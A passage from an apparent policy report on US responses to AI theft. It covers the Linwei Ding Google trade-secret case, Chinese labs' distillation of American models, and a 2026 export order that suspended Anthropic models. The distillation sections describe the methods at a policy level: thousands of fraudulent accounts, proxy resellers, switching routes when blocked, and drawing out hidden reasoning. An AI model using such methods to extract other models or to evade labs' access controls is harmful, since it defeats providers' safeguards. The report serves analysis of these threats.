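The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight. A grand jury indicted him on March 5, about nine weeks after Google discovered the theft.

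Google's logs had recorded the theft, but the company checked them only after Ding publicly pitched investors, which a spy working for a state would have no reason to do. Ding was careless and used a notes app, yet he went undetected for a year and a half, which supports the RAND experts' view that insiders can easily leak such secrets. The case also shows how quickly the government can act once a company reports a theft, whereas OpenAI did not report its 2023 breach to the government.

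### Theft and economic espionage

The first indictment had four counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to 14 counts by charging Ding with both theft and economic espionage for each of the seven categories. The two crimes differ mainly in who the thief intends to benefit.

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who the theft is meant to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, an entity it controls, or its agent |
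| Required state of mind | Intends that benefit, and intends or knows that the theft will injure the owner | Intends or knows that the theft will benefit the foreign government, entity or agent |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years, $250,000 | 15 years, $5 million |
| Jury, January 2026 | Guilty on all seven | Guilty on all seven |
| Judge, August 2026 | Convictions stand | Acquitted on all seven |
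| Who is appealing | Ding | The Justice Department |

Ding argued before the trial that he couldn't be guilty of economic espionage because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument in June 2025. He wrote that the law requires no such involvement, despite the word "espionage" in its title, Courthouse News reported. A thief who acts alone can therefore be guilty if he knows or intends that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

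Chhabria already doubted that Ding fit this description. At a hearing in April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In his June ruling he wrote that the claim that Ding wanted to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious", but he let the jury hear the claim.

The trial took 11 days. Prosecutors relied mostly on Ding's actions in late 2023 to show that he meant to help the Chinese government. His slides for investors cited national policies that promote AI. He applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, which rewards people for bringing expertise to China, and promised to help the country match international levels of computing power. An internal Zhisuan memo named government agencies and universities as customers. According to the U.S. Department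 of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he also intended to help two state-controlled entities by working on an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

The defense argued that the documents weren't trade secrets. The law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files. They also called Google's system of confidentiality labels incoherent. They said Ding had never used the files, sold them or passed them on, so the government was asking the jury to guess what he would have done. The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on every count.

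### Why the espionage convictions failed

Ding asked the judge for an acquittal or a new trial. Chhabria rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, and on June 29 he refused to overturn the verdict on the theft counts. He left the question of the Chinese government for later.

At a hearing, he said it was "very hard" to infer Ding's intent in April 2023 from what Ding did that autumn. The charged thefts ended in April, but the evidence about government customers and the talent program was from September to December.

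The prosecutors answered that Ding could have planned to work with the Chinese government as early as May 2022, when he started copying. They also pointed to December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. By then he had certainly begun seeking state support. Chhabria replied that they had never told the jury that this download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said the prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

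On August 20 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. By late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the judge's order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

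The ruling partly depends on how prosecutors presented the case, so it doesn't show that Chinese agencies would have gained nothing. If Zhisuan had succeeded, those agencies might well have become its customers. An engineer who steals for his own startup and only later seeks state contracts may help a government as much as a recruited spy, but the espionage law is much harder to apply to him.

A criminal court also requires more certainty than officials need for other decisions. Congress reorganized the nuclear weapons laboratories in 1999 without knowing who had leaked the warhead design. Supporters of tighter control of AI companies in 2026 could likewise have cited the jury's verdict, which stood for almost seven months. The verdict would have been a weak argument for a takeover, though, because Ding had not taken a model and the FBI caught him before he built anything.

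### The sentence and the appeals

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay Google's losses, which the court put at nearly $190,000. Reports disagree about the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000.

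The Justice Department is appealing to have Ding's espionage convictions reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). If it wins, the appeals court could restore the jury's verdict without another trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding is appealing his theft convictions.

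Ding received a shorter sentence than Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who took files from Google's self-driving car program before joining Uber. In that earlier case, Levandowski got 18 months in prison, although no foreign country was involved. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that the judge called Levandowski's crime the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen.

Hao Zhang's case is closer to what prosecutors alleged against Ding. Zhang, a Chinese citizen, stole secrets from Avago and Skyworks, two American makers of wireless chips, and used some of Avago's secrets in patents under his own name. After a four-day trial without a jury, a federal judge in California convicted him of economic espionage and theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Zhang had worked on the technology with Tianjin University, a state institution, which gave prosecutors the kind of link to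 the Chinese government that they lacked in Ding's case.

### Sanctions on Ding's backers

The case has had few visible effects on policy. The clearest came almost three years after Google discovered the theft. On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected to MiraclePlus under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law that took effect in January 2023 and targets foreigners involved in major thefts of American trade secrets.

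The law requires the president to choose at least five penalties from a list for each foreign entity the government identifies. The penalties for one MiraclePlus fund include a freeze on its property, a ban on almost all transactions with it, and limits on loans from US financial institutions, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog. The government had first used the law only that February, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

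The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, a significant theft. It didn't have to show that the Chinese government gained from the theft. The administration could therefore punish the Chinese companies without going back to a jury, even though a judge had ruled two months earlier that prosecutors hadn't proved a link to the state. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious," promised unspecified countermeasures, and said that China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

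Other measures that might look like responses to the case predate it. The Justice and Commerce departments set up a joint strike force against illegal exports of sensitive technology in February 2023 (Adams and Brown, 2026, *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*). Ding was still uploading files at the time, without Google's knowledge.

Even people who thought the verdict called for a stronger response didn't ask for government control of AI companies. Shortly after the trial, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington national security research institute, published *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026). It recommended more investigations of Chinese spying, more money and staff for enforcing export controls, and closer scrutiny by agencies that fund research. It also praised the cooperation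 between Google and federal investigators.

### Why the prosecution left Google alone

A criminal case, whether against Ding or the OpenAI engineer accused in autumn 2026, concerns one person's actions. The court can imprison him, fine him, confiscate his gains and make him compensate the victim. Google was not on trial, so Chhabria had no reason to decide who should have access to its chip designs or whether the government should screen its engineers.

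The trade secrets law also gives prosecutors a reason to defend the victim's security. To convict Ding of theft, they had to show that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect its files, and the indictment lists its guards, cameras, badge checks and network monitoring. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had been careless. The government persuaded the jury that Google's protections met the legal standard, whereas officials in the forecast of a takeover conclude from a theft that private companies can't protect their technology.

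That standard is easier to meet than withstanding a foreign intelligence service. Officials could accept the verdict and still think Google's security was too weak for a frontier model, but they would have to act on that belief through a regulator, a contract or a new law.

Treating the company as a victim also makes it easier for it to ask for help. Google reported Ding to the authorities and its employees testified against him, even though this exposed some embarrassing evidence about how many people could read its secrets. If a lab expected to lose control of its research by reporting a theft, it would have a strong reason to investigate quietly and keep the result to itself.

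## Distillation of American models by Chinese companies, 2025 to 2026

Since January 2025, American AI labs have accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. The White House made the same accusation in April 2026, and in September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies. The companies allegedly sent American models millions of questions, often through disguised accounts, and kept the answers. They are not accused of stealing the models' weights.

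Officials already describe the distillation as theft and blame China, so the dispute is closer to the forecast than the Google case is. So far they have responded mainly with warnings, offers to share information and talks with Beijing, and none of these has given the government more power over an American lab.

### DeepSeek and the labs' first reports

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI soon said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, but it gave no details. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence". The most specific claim was that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, according to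 Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, and the API is the interface that lets programs send questions to a model.

The public therefore had to trust the company that complained, its investor and a government official. What Microsoft saw suggested that someone had collected answers in bulk, but it didn't show that DeepSeek had used them to train R1, as alleged.

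In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect output from OpenAI's models and had disguised the requests by sending them through third-party services. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models that month, and Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

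| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use by software agents |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by software agents |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, and scores for other answers |

DeepSeek used Claude in a different way, to score answers. A lab can use such scores to train its own model to give answers that score well.

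Commercial proxy services supplied the accounts used for distillation. Just Security describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic banned accounts, replacements appeared within hours.

### The White House memo and the accusations of summer 2026

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released a memo signed by its director, Michael Kratsios. He wrote that the government had information about large distillation campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. He argued that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that they could remove the models' safeguards. But he defended ordinary distillation, which many developers use to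 make smaller and cheaper models.

The memo committed the government to little. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios promised to share information about the campaigns with American companies and help them coordinate their defenses. He also said the administration would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the policy institute IAPS urged the White House to say which legal powers it meant to use.

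Trump's trip to Beijing, due the next month, may help explain the caution. Observers expected him to seek economic concessions there, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A public accusation could strengthen his position, while sanctions on China's best-known AI companies could have spoiled the trip.

In June Anthropic sent a letter accusing Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models, of a larger campaign than the other three combined. It alleged about 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts over six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). That is almost 700,000 exchanges a day, but only about 27 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. To catch such a campaign, a lab has to notice that thousands of ordinary-looking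 accounts are coordinated.

On July 22 Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop its new model, Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He didn't say how the government knew this. Moonshot didn't reply to Johnson. On its website, the company said K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but beat the other models it had tested.

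Kratsios also said that Moonshot had trained models on GB300 servers, advanced machines with Nvidia chips, bought or used through Thailand. If he was right on both points, K3's strength came partly from the answers of American models and partly from American chips, and outsiders could not easily tell how much each contributed.

### What the security agencies asserted in September

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

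The agencies described the methods in more detail than the White House had. The companies reached American models through resellers called "transfer stations" and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. Their software switched to another route when a lab blocked one. It also checked the quality of the answers, in case the lab was deliberately degrading them.

The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence writing, "likely" normally means a chance of roughly 55 to 80 percent. Even if the government was aware of what the companies were doing, it may not have ordered it, paid for it or received the results. The advisory therefore describes extraction by companies that a state probably knew about, rather than the theft by a foreign state that begins the takeover forecast.

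The agencies were much firmer in saying that distillation was the core of the companies' AI development, and cited the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as their reason. This inference is weak, because the amount of data a company collects shows how much it wanted the data but not how much the data improved its model.

Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek took data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later, but the dates still don't fit. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems don't refute the main accusation, which three American labs had already made from their own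 records, but they make the advisory a poor guide to what each Chinese model learned from which American model.

The agencies gave the labs advice but no orders. They recommended looking for suspicious accounts and usage, subtly altering responses to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful, and sharing intelligence with other companies.

### How Chinese officials and developers replied

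At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation of American models could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. Three people familiar with the talks described the American warning to Reuters, and a US official described the Chinese reply, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Neither the Commerce Department nor China's internet regulator commented.

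Distillation is a standard technique. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distill each other's models. Chinese researchers have described the practice openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, government documents and other records. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained an Alibaba model on 10,750 examples in two languages. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

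The American complaint is mainly about deception and scale. The Chinese defense that distillation is a standard technique only partly addresses this, because distillation doesn't normally require thousands of false accounts. The accusation is also awkward for American labs to make, because writers, artists and news organizations are suing them for training on their work without permission or payment.

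Chinese government documents also encourage distillation, according to AsiaOne. In January 2026, eight agencies included it in guidance on AI for manufacturing as a way to make models cheaper to run. The documents contain no instruction to distill American models. They are consistent with the advisory's claim that Beijing knew about the practice, but they aren't evidence that it directed the campaigns.

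### How much distillation helps

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. No public measurement settles the question, because only the Chinese labs know how their models would have turned out without training on American models' outputs.

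*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that, by Anthropic's count, DeepSeek had only about 1 percent as many exchanges with Claude as MiniMax, yet it makes some of China's most powerful models. If distillation mattered most, one would expect MiniMax to have the stronger models. The comparison is suggestive at best, since Anthropic could count only the exchanges it had detected with its own models. DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI, and 150,000 well-chosen exchanges may improve a model more than millions of routine ones.

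Small amounts of data can help with particular skills. Anthropic's definition of a successful attempt uses about 10,000 transcripts. Alibaba's alleged total was nearly 3,000 times that number, though it counts single exchanges, which are usually shorter than a transcript of a whole task.

The best evidence about a whole model is indirect. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter said that American labs' improved defenses against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that Z.AI had relied on answers from American models enough that losing them contributed to the delay. But the claim comes from one anonymous source and describes only a partial cause.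 That same week, Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, Z.AI can still make progress through its own engineering.

Distillation can't make up for a shortage of computing power, which may slow Chinese labs more. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses its overseas computing entirely.

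Distillation also helps a follower keep up more than it helps it take the lead, because a distiller can copy only what another model can already do. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. The lag may now be shorter in hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reported in November that a new model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. An American lab had made the comparison in September, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Zhipu could hardly have collected millions of answers from a model that Anthropic wasn't selling. It may have copied the skill from later American models, developed it independently, or both.

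Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, study how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities. Better customer checks could slow China's progress considerably if distillation is the main reason for it, but even perfect checks would leave most of that progress untouched if distillation is one reason among several.

### Why the law is unclear

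Distillation often breaches a contract, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. But a breach of contract is normally a matter for a civil lawsuit, and a criminal case needs a statute that covers distillation. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China, in testimony titled *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, that it was uncertain whether the laws on computer fraud, digital copyright or economic espionage apply.

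Copyright law fits distillation worst. The labs can own the copyright in their software, but distillers never see the software. They collect text written by a model, which American law protects only if a person contributed enough of it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but a lab that relied on it would have to show what copyrighted work its account checks were protecting.

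Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding under the Economic Espionage Act, which applies only to trade secrets. Ding copied internal Google files, but distillation uses answers that a model gives to anyone with an account. The labs' best reply is that thousands of coordinated accounts can reveal more about a model than any ordinary customer could learn. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, where a competitor mass-copied life insurance quotes from a website. Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling helps the labs, because the case also involved a private database and allegations of copied code.

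Sokhansanj makes an exception for hidden information, such as the full private reasoning a model produces before it answers. In July he saw no evidence that distillers were getting it. Two months later the NSA, CISA and FBI listed the extraction of models' reasoning among the companies' advanced tactics. If the agencies meant reasoning that the labs deliberately withhold, the trade secret argument is stronger than he thought.

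Prosecutors would then have to prove that a company meant to benefit the Chinese government, or knew it would, which is the problem that undid the espionage charges against Ding. Proving that the government was aware of the distillation wouldn't be enough, because a company can distill a model simply to sell a better product.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the most promising of the three, although the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a police officer had taken money to search a license plate database. The Court ruled that he hadn't violated the Act, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he used it for an improper purpose. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account probably doesn't violate the Act by training a rival model on the answers, although this breaks the lab's rules.

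In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. A Chinese lab that returns under a false identity after a ban looks more like those defendants than like the police officer. The crime would be getting past the American lab's controls, so the law would not stop distillation by anyone who got access honestly. Just Security notes that prosecutors could seldom bring defendants in China to trial.

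### What the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would change

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on April 15, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later, a day before the White House memo. The bill was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), an article in a student journal, urged its passage.

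The bill would legally define the conduct that existing statutes miss. A "model extraction attack" would be the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, if the distiller also evaded access controls, used false credentials, or broke terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the distiller's purpose from the volume and pattern of questions, coordination between accounts, or how the questions matched another model's development. The judge in Ding's case refused to infer intent from later events, so this rule would make the government's task much easier.

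As introduced, the bill sets out these steps:

1. Within 180 days, the State Department and other agencies identify the foreign companies that have carried out such attacks, and the services that sell them accounts.
2. The State Department publishes a list of the attackers.
3. Within 210 days, a committee of officials votes on whether to put companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology.
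4. The president may freeze the companies' American property and ban transactions with them.

The required vote would cover only companies identified after the first assessment was complete. A company that stopped in time could avoid the vote, though the president could still impose sanctions for earlier attacks. The bill doesn't make distillation itself a crime, and its criminal penalties apply to people who violate the sanctions. Lohn doubted that the bill had the "teeth" to live up to its title, but thought it might help to make the conduct explicitly illicit.

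In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but thinks its definition is too broad. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so a lab could change what counts as an attack by rewriting its terms. She would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it lists, since the accusations would probably rest on what the labs themselves reported. The inconsistent dates in the September advisory support her case for publishing the evidence.

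American labs would have few new duties under H.R. 8283. Reporting attacks and taking part in consultations would be voluntary, and the government would need a lab's permission to publish its confidential information. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) identifies a burden on American businesses from having to avoid sanctioned companies. The office expected that cost to be small and estimated the government's own spending at $35 million through 2031.

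Two other bills also rely on cooperation. In July Senator Adam Schiff proposed a legal defense for labs that work together against distillation and other threats, because labs fear legal trouble if they coordinate with competitors (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). In October Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the government's standards agency define distillation attacks and then write voluntary guidance on them (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Harrigan said that rivals could stay 6 to 12 months behind the United States while spending 5 to 10 percent as much, then overtake it if the American AI market faltered.

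### What the government had done by late 2026

The government responded more slowly than in the satellite affair, when Congress changed the law six months after the main press reports. The White House memo came 15 months after the first accusations against DeepSeek, and the advisory followed almost five months later.

By mid-October 2026, the government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Z.AI had been on the list since January 2025, but that was for its work on AI for the Chinese military. In October 2026, the administration sanctioned Ding's company and its backers under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. Just Security argues that this law is harder to use against distillers because it again depends on whether a model's answers are trade secrets.

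Trade relations also gave the administration reasons to hold back. In January 2026 it had eased Chinese commercial buyers' access to certain advanced American chips. As part of a trade truce, it had also suspended a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies' subsidiaries. Beijing could answer sanctions by cutting off rare earth minerals, and American industry had few other sources for some of them. Just Security still favored acting in stages, starting with the Entity List and ending with a freeze on the companies' assets. It argued that the labs' own defenses don't deter a company that faces almost no penalty when caught.

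The strongest measure of the autumn was a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19. It requires licenses for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing in overseas data centers. The rule makes distillation less useful because distillers need that computing for training, but it applies whether or not a company has distilled a model.

The American companies that came under pressure in Congress were customers of Chinese AI. For their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for documents about their use of Chinese models. The committees consulted the frontier labs as experts. The committees' recommendations include penalizing illicit extraction and building American alternatives to the cheap Chinese models.

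So the dispute gave the government no new authority over the labs' research, staff or releases. The export order of June 2026 did restrict a lab, but mainly for other reasons. In this dispute the labs were the victims and the main witnesses, as Google was in Ding's case, and they asked the government for help. Anthropic also strengthened its own defenses in October by stopping users from editing a conversation's history, one of the ways to draw out a model's reasoning, according to Zhou.

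A takeover would also do little to stop distillation. Outsiders can collect a model's answers as long as the lab sells access to it, no matter who runs the lab, and the government could prevent this only by restricting who may use the model. Some experts want more control over the labs' security. Lohn suggested that CISA might be able to require AI companies to adopt security measures, or at least to report breaches. He also told Congress to demand proof that the labs can protect their technology before giving them public support, such as help with data centers. Such conditions would be a security mandate, and Lohn argued for them by citing hacking and breaches as well as distillation.

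### China's plans to protect its own models

By 2026 Chinese companies also had models worth protecting. In July, Beijing was reportedly planning to bring the country's leading models under national security law. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones.

Such a plan would conflict with China's policy of spreading its models abroad. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and companies such as Moonshot and Z.AI publish the weights of leading models for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, and foreign developers can run them on their own computers and collect as many answers as they like without using false accounts.

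Beijing would therefore have to protect its best models before their release, by making companies withhold the weights or seek permission to publish them. This would give it the final say over releases, a power Washington has not sought in response to distillation.

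## Federal restrictions on AI labs in 2026 that followed no theft

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone until the department lifted the order on June 30. That autumn, the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause research on breaking encryption.

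No proven theft preceded either step. Officials worried about what an adversary might do with the models or the research. Anthropic kept its owners and managers, but the June order still meets the definition of a takeover because the government had the final say over the release of two models and over which staff could use them. The takeover was brief and covered only those two models.

### The quarrel before the order

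The administration and Anthropic were already in conflict. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow their models to be used for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defense contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic challenged the label in federal court.

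Even so, parts of the government depended on the company. In April, Anthropic had begun giving selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. This program, Project Glasswing, grew to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries (Defense One, 2026). The Cairo Review mentions reports from early June that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

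On June 2 the White House issued an executive order on frontier AI that rejected a licensing system. It set up a voluntary 30-day process for labs to show the government new models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on one lab.

### From release to shutdown in three days

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking requests. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted Glasswing partners. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it as a letter and threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic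 Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the deadline at roughly 90 minutes. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the programmer Willison recorded the shutdown from outside, using a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Either the deadline was looser than the law firm thought or officials let Anthropic miss it.

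Anthropic could in principle have blocked only foreigners, but it had no reliable way to identify them. People sign up for a cloud service with an email address and aren't asked for a passport. Location is a poor substitute for nationality, because many foreigners live in the United States and anyone can disguise where they are connecting from. The R Street Institute, a free-market research group, argued that this made compliance impossible without a full shutdown. It also pointed out that an American could still have questioned the model and forwarded the answers abroad.

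Business customers faced the same difficulty. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies that had built the models into their own software to find every tool that used them, since a foreign employee or contractor might reach a controlled model through one of those tools.

The NSA's red teams, which play the attacker to find weak points, also lost access to Mythos under the order because their authority to use it came through Glasswing, according to an official cited in an Economist post that Defense One relayed.

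On June 26, Commerce Secretary Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations on an approved list, and the company restored access for a set of American organizations. On June 30, he withdrew the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

### How an export-control letter works

The Commerce Department normally writes export rules for whole categories of goods, and it often has to publish a draft and take comments first. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets it inform a single company by letter that a particular export needs a license. These "is informed" letters take effect at once and aren't published. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the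 Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

A letter of this kind could affect an engineer in San Francisco because the deemed-export rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. An export license requirement can therefore determine which of a company's own employees may do their jobs.

The letter relied on two provisions, according to HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news service. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a license requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will use the item or obtain it from someone else. Lutnick named China and Russia as examples, but the order covered citizens of every country except the United States. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration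 official, calling it "cartoonish" to ban Britain while favoring exports of advanced AI chips to China.

### What lawyers made of it

Lawfare, a legal publication, saw "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the order but thought the supply-chain label was legally dubious. Just Security considered the legal tool familiar but called the order's breadth unprecedented. According to Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

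The most technical objection is that someone who uses Fable 5 through a website receives only text, never the weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers the argument that each answer is technology released to the user. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers. Answers the model has not yet written are at most potential access, and Commerce's own export bureau has taken the position that potential access isn't a release. The essay also considers whether Commerce could have put the models on its list of controlled items instead.

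This objection is strong for ordinary customers but weaker for Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom presumably work with the weights or unpublished training methods, which are technology in the usual sense. The labs' complaints about distillation also support Commerce's position a little, because if thousands of answers can transfer a model's abilities to a Chinese competitor, the answers contain some of the technology.

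In a letter of June 18 released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 law requires, before treating the models as an emerging technology. They also asked for the factual basis for the claimed risk of military intelligence use.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for the government. Export controls have long covered software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. If officials think a flaw may be giving foreigners access to hacking abilities, it is cautious to stop access first and examine the technical details later, because officials can't take back what foreigners have already learned. This argument supports a short suspension better than a long one, and a ban on foreign customers better than a ban on foreign staff,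 who already knew how the model worked.

Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the order ended after 18 days with these questions unresolved. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending technology transfer laws to the mere use of a model. If a court accepted that extension, Commerce could stop foreigners from using almost any advanced model by sending a letter.

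### The workaround that set off the order

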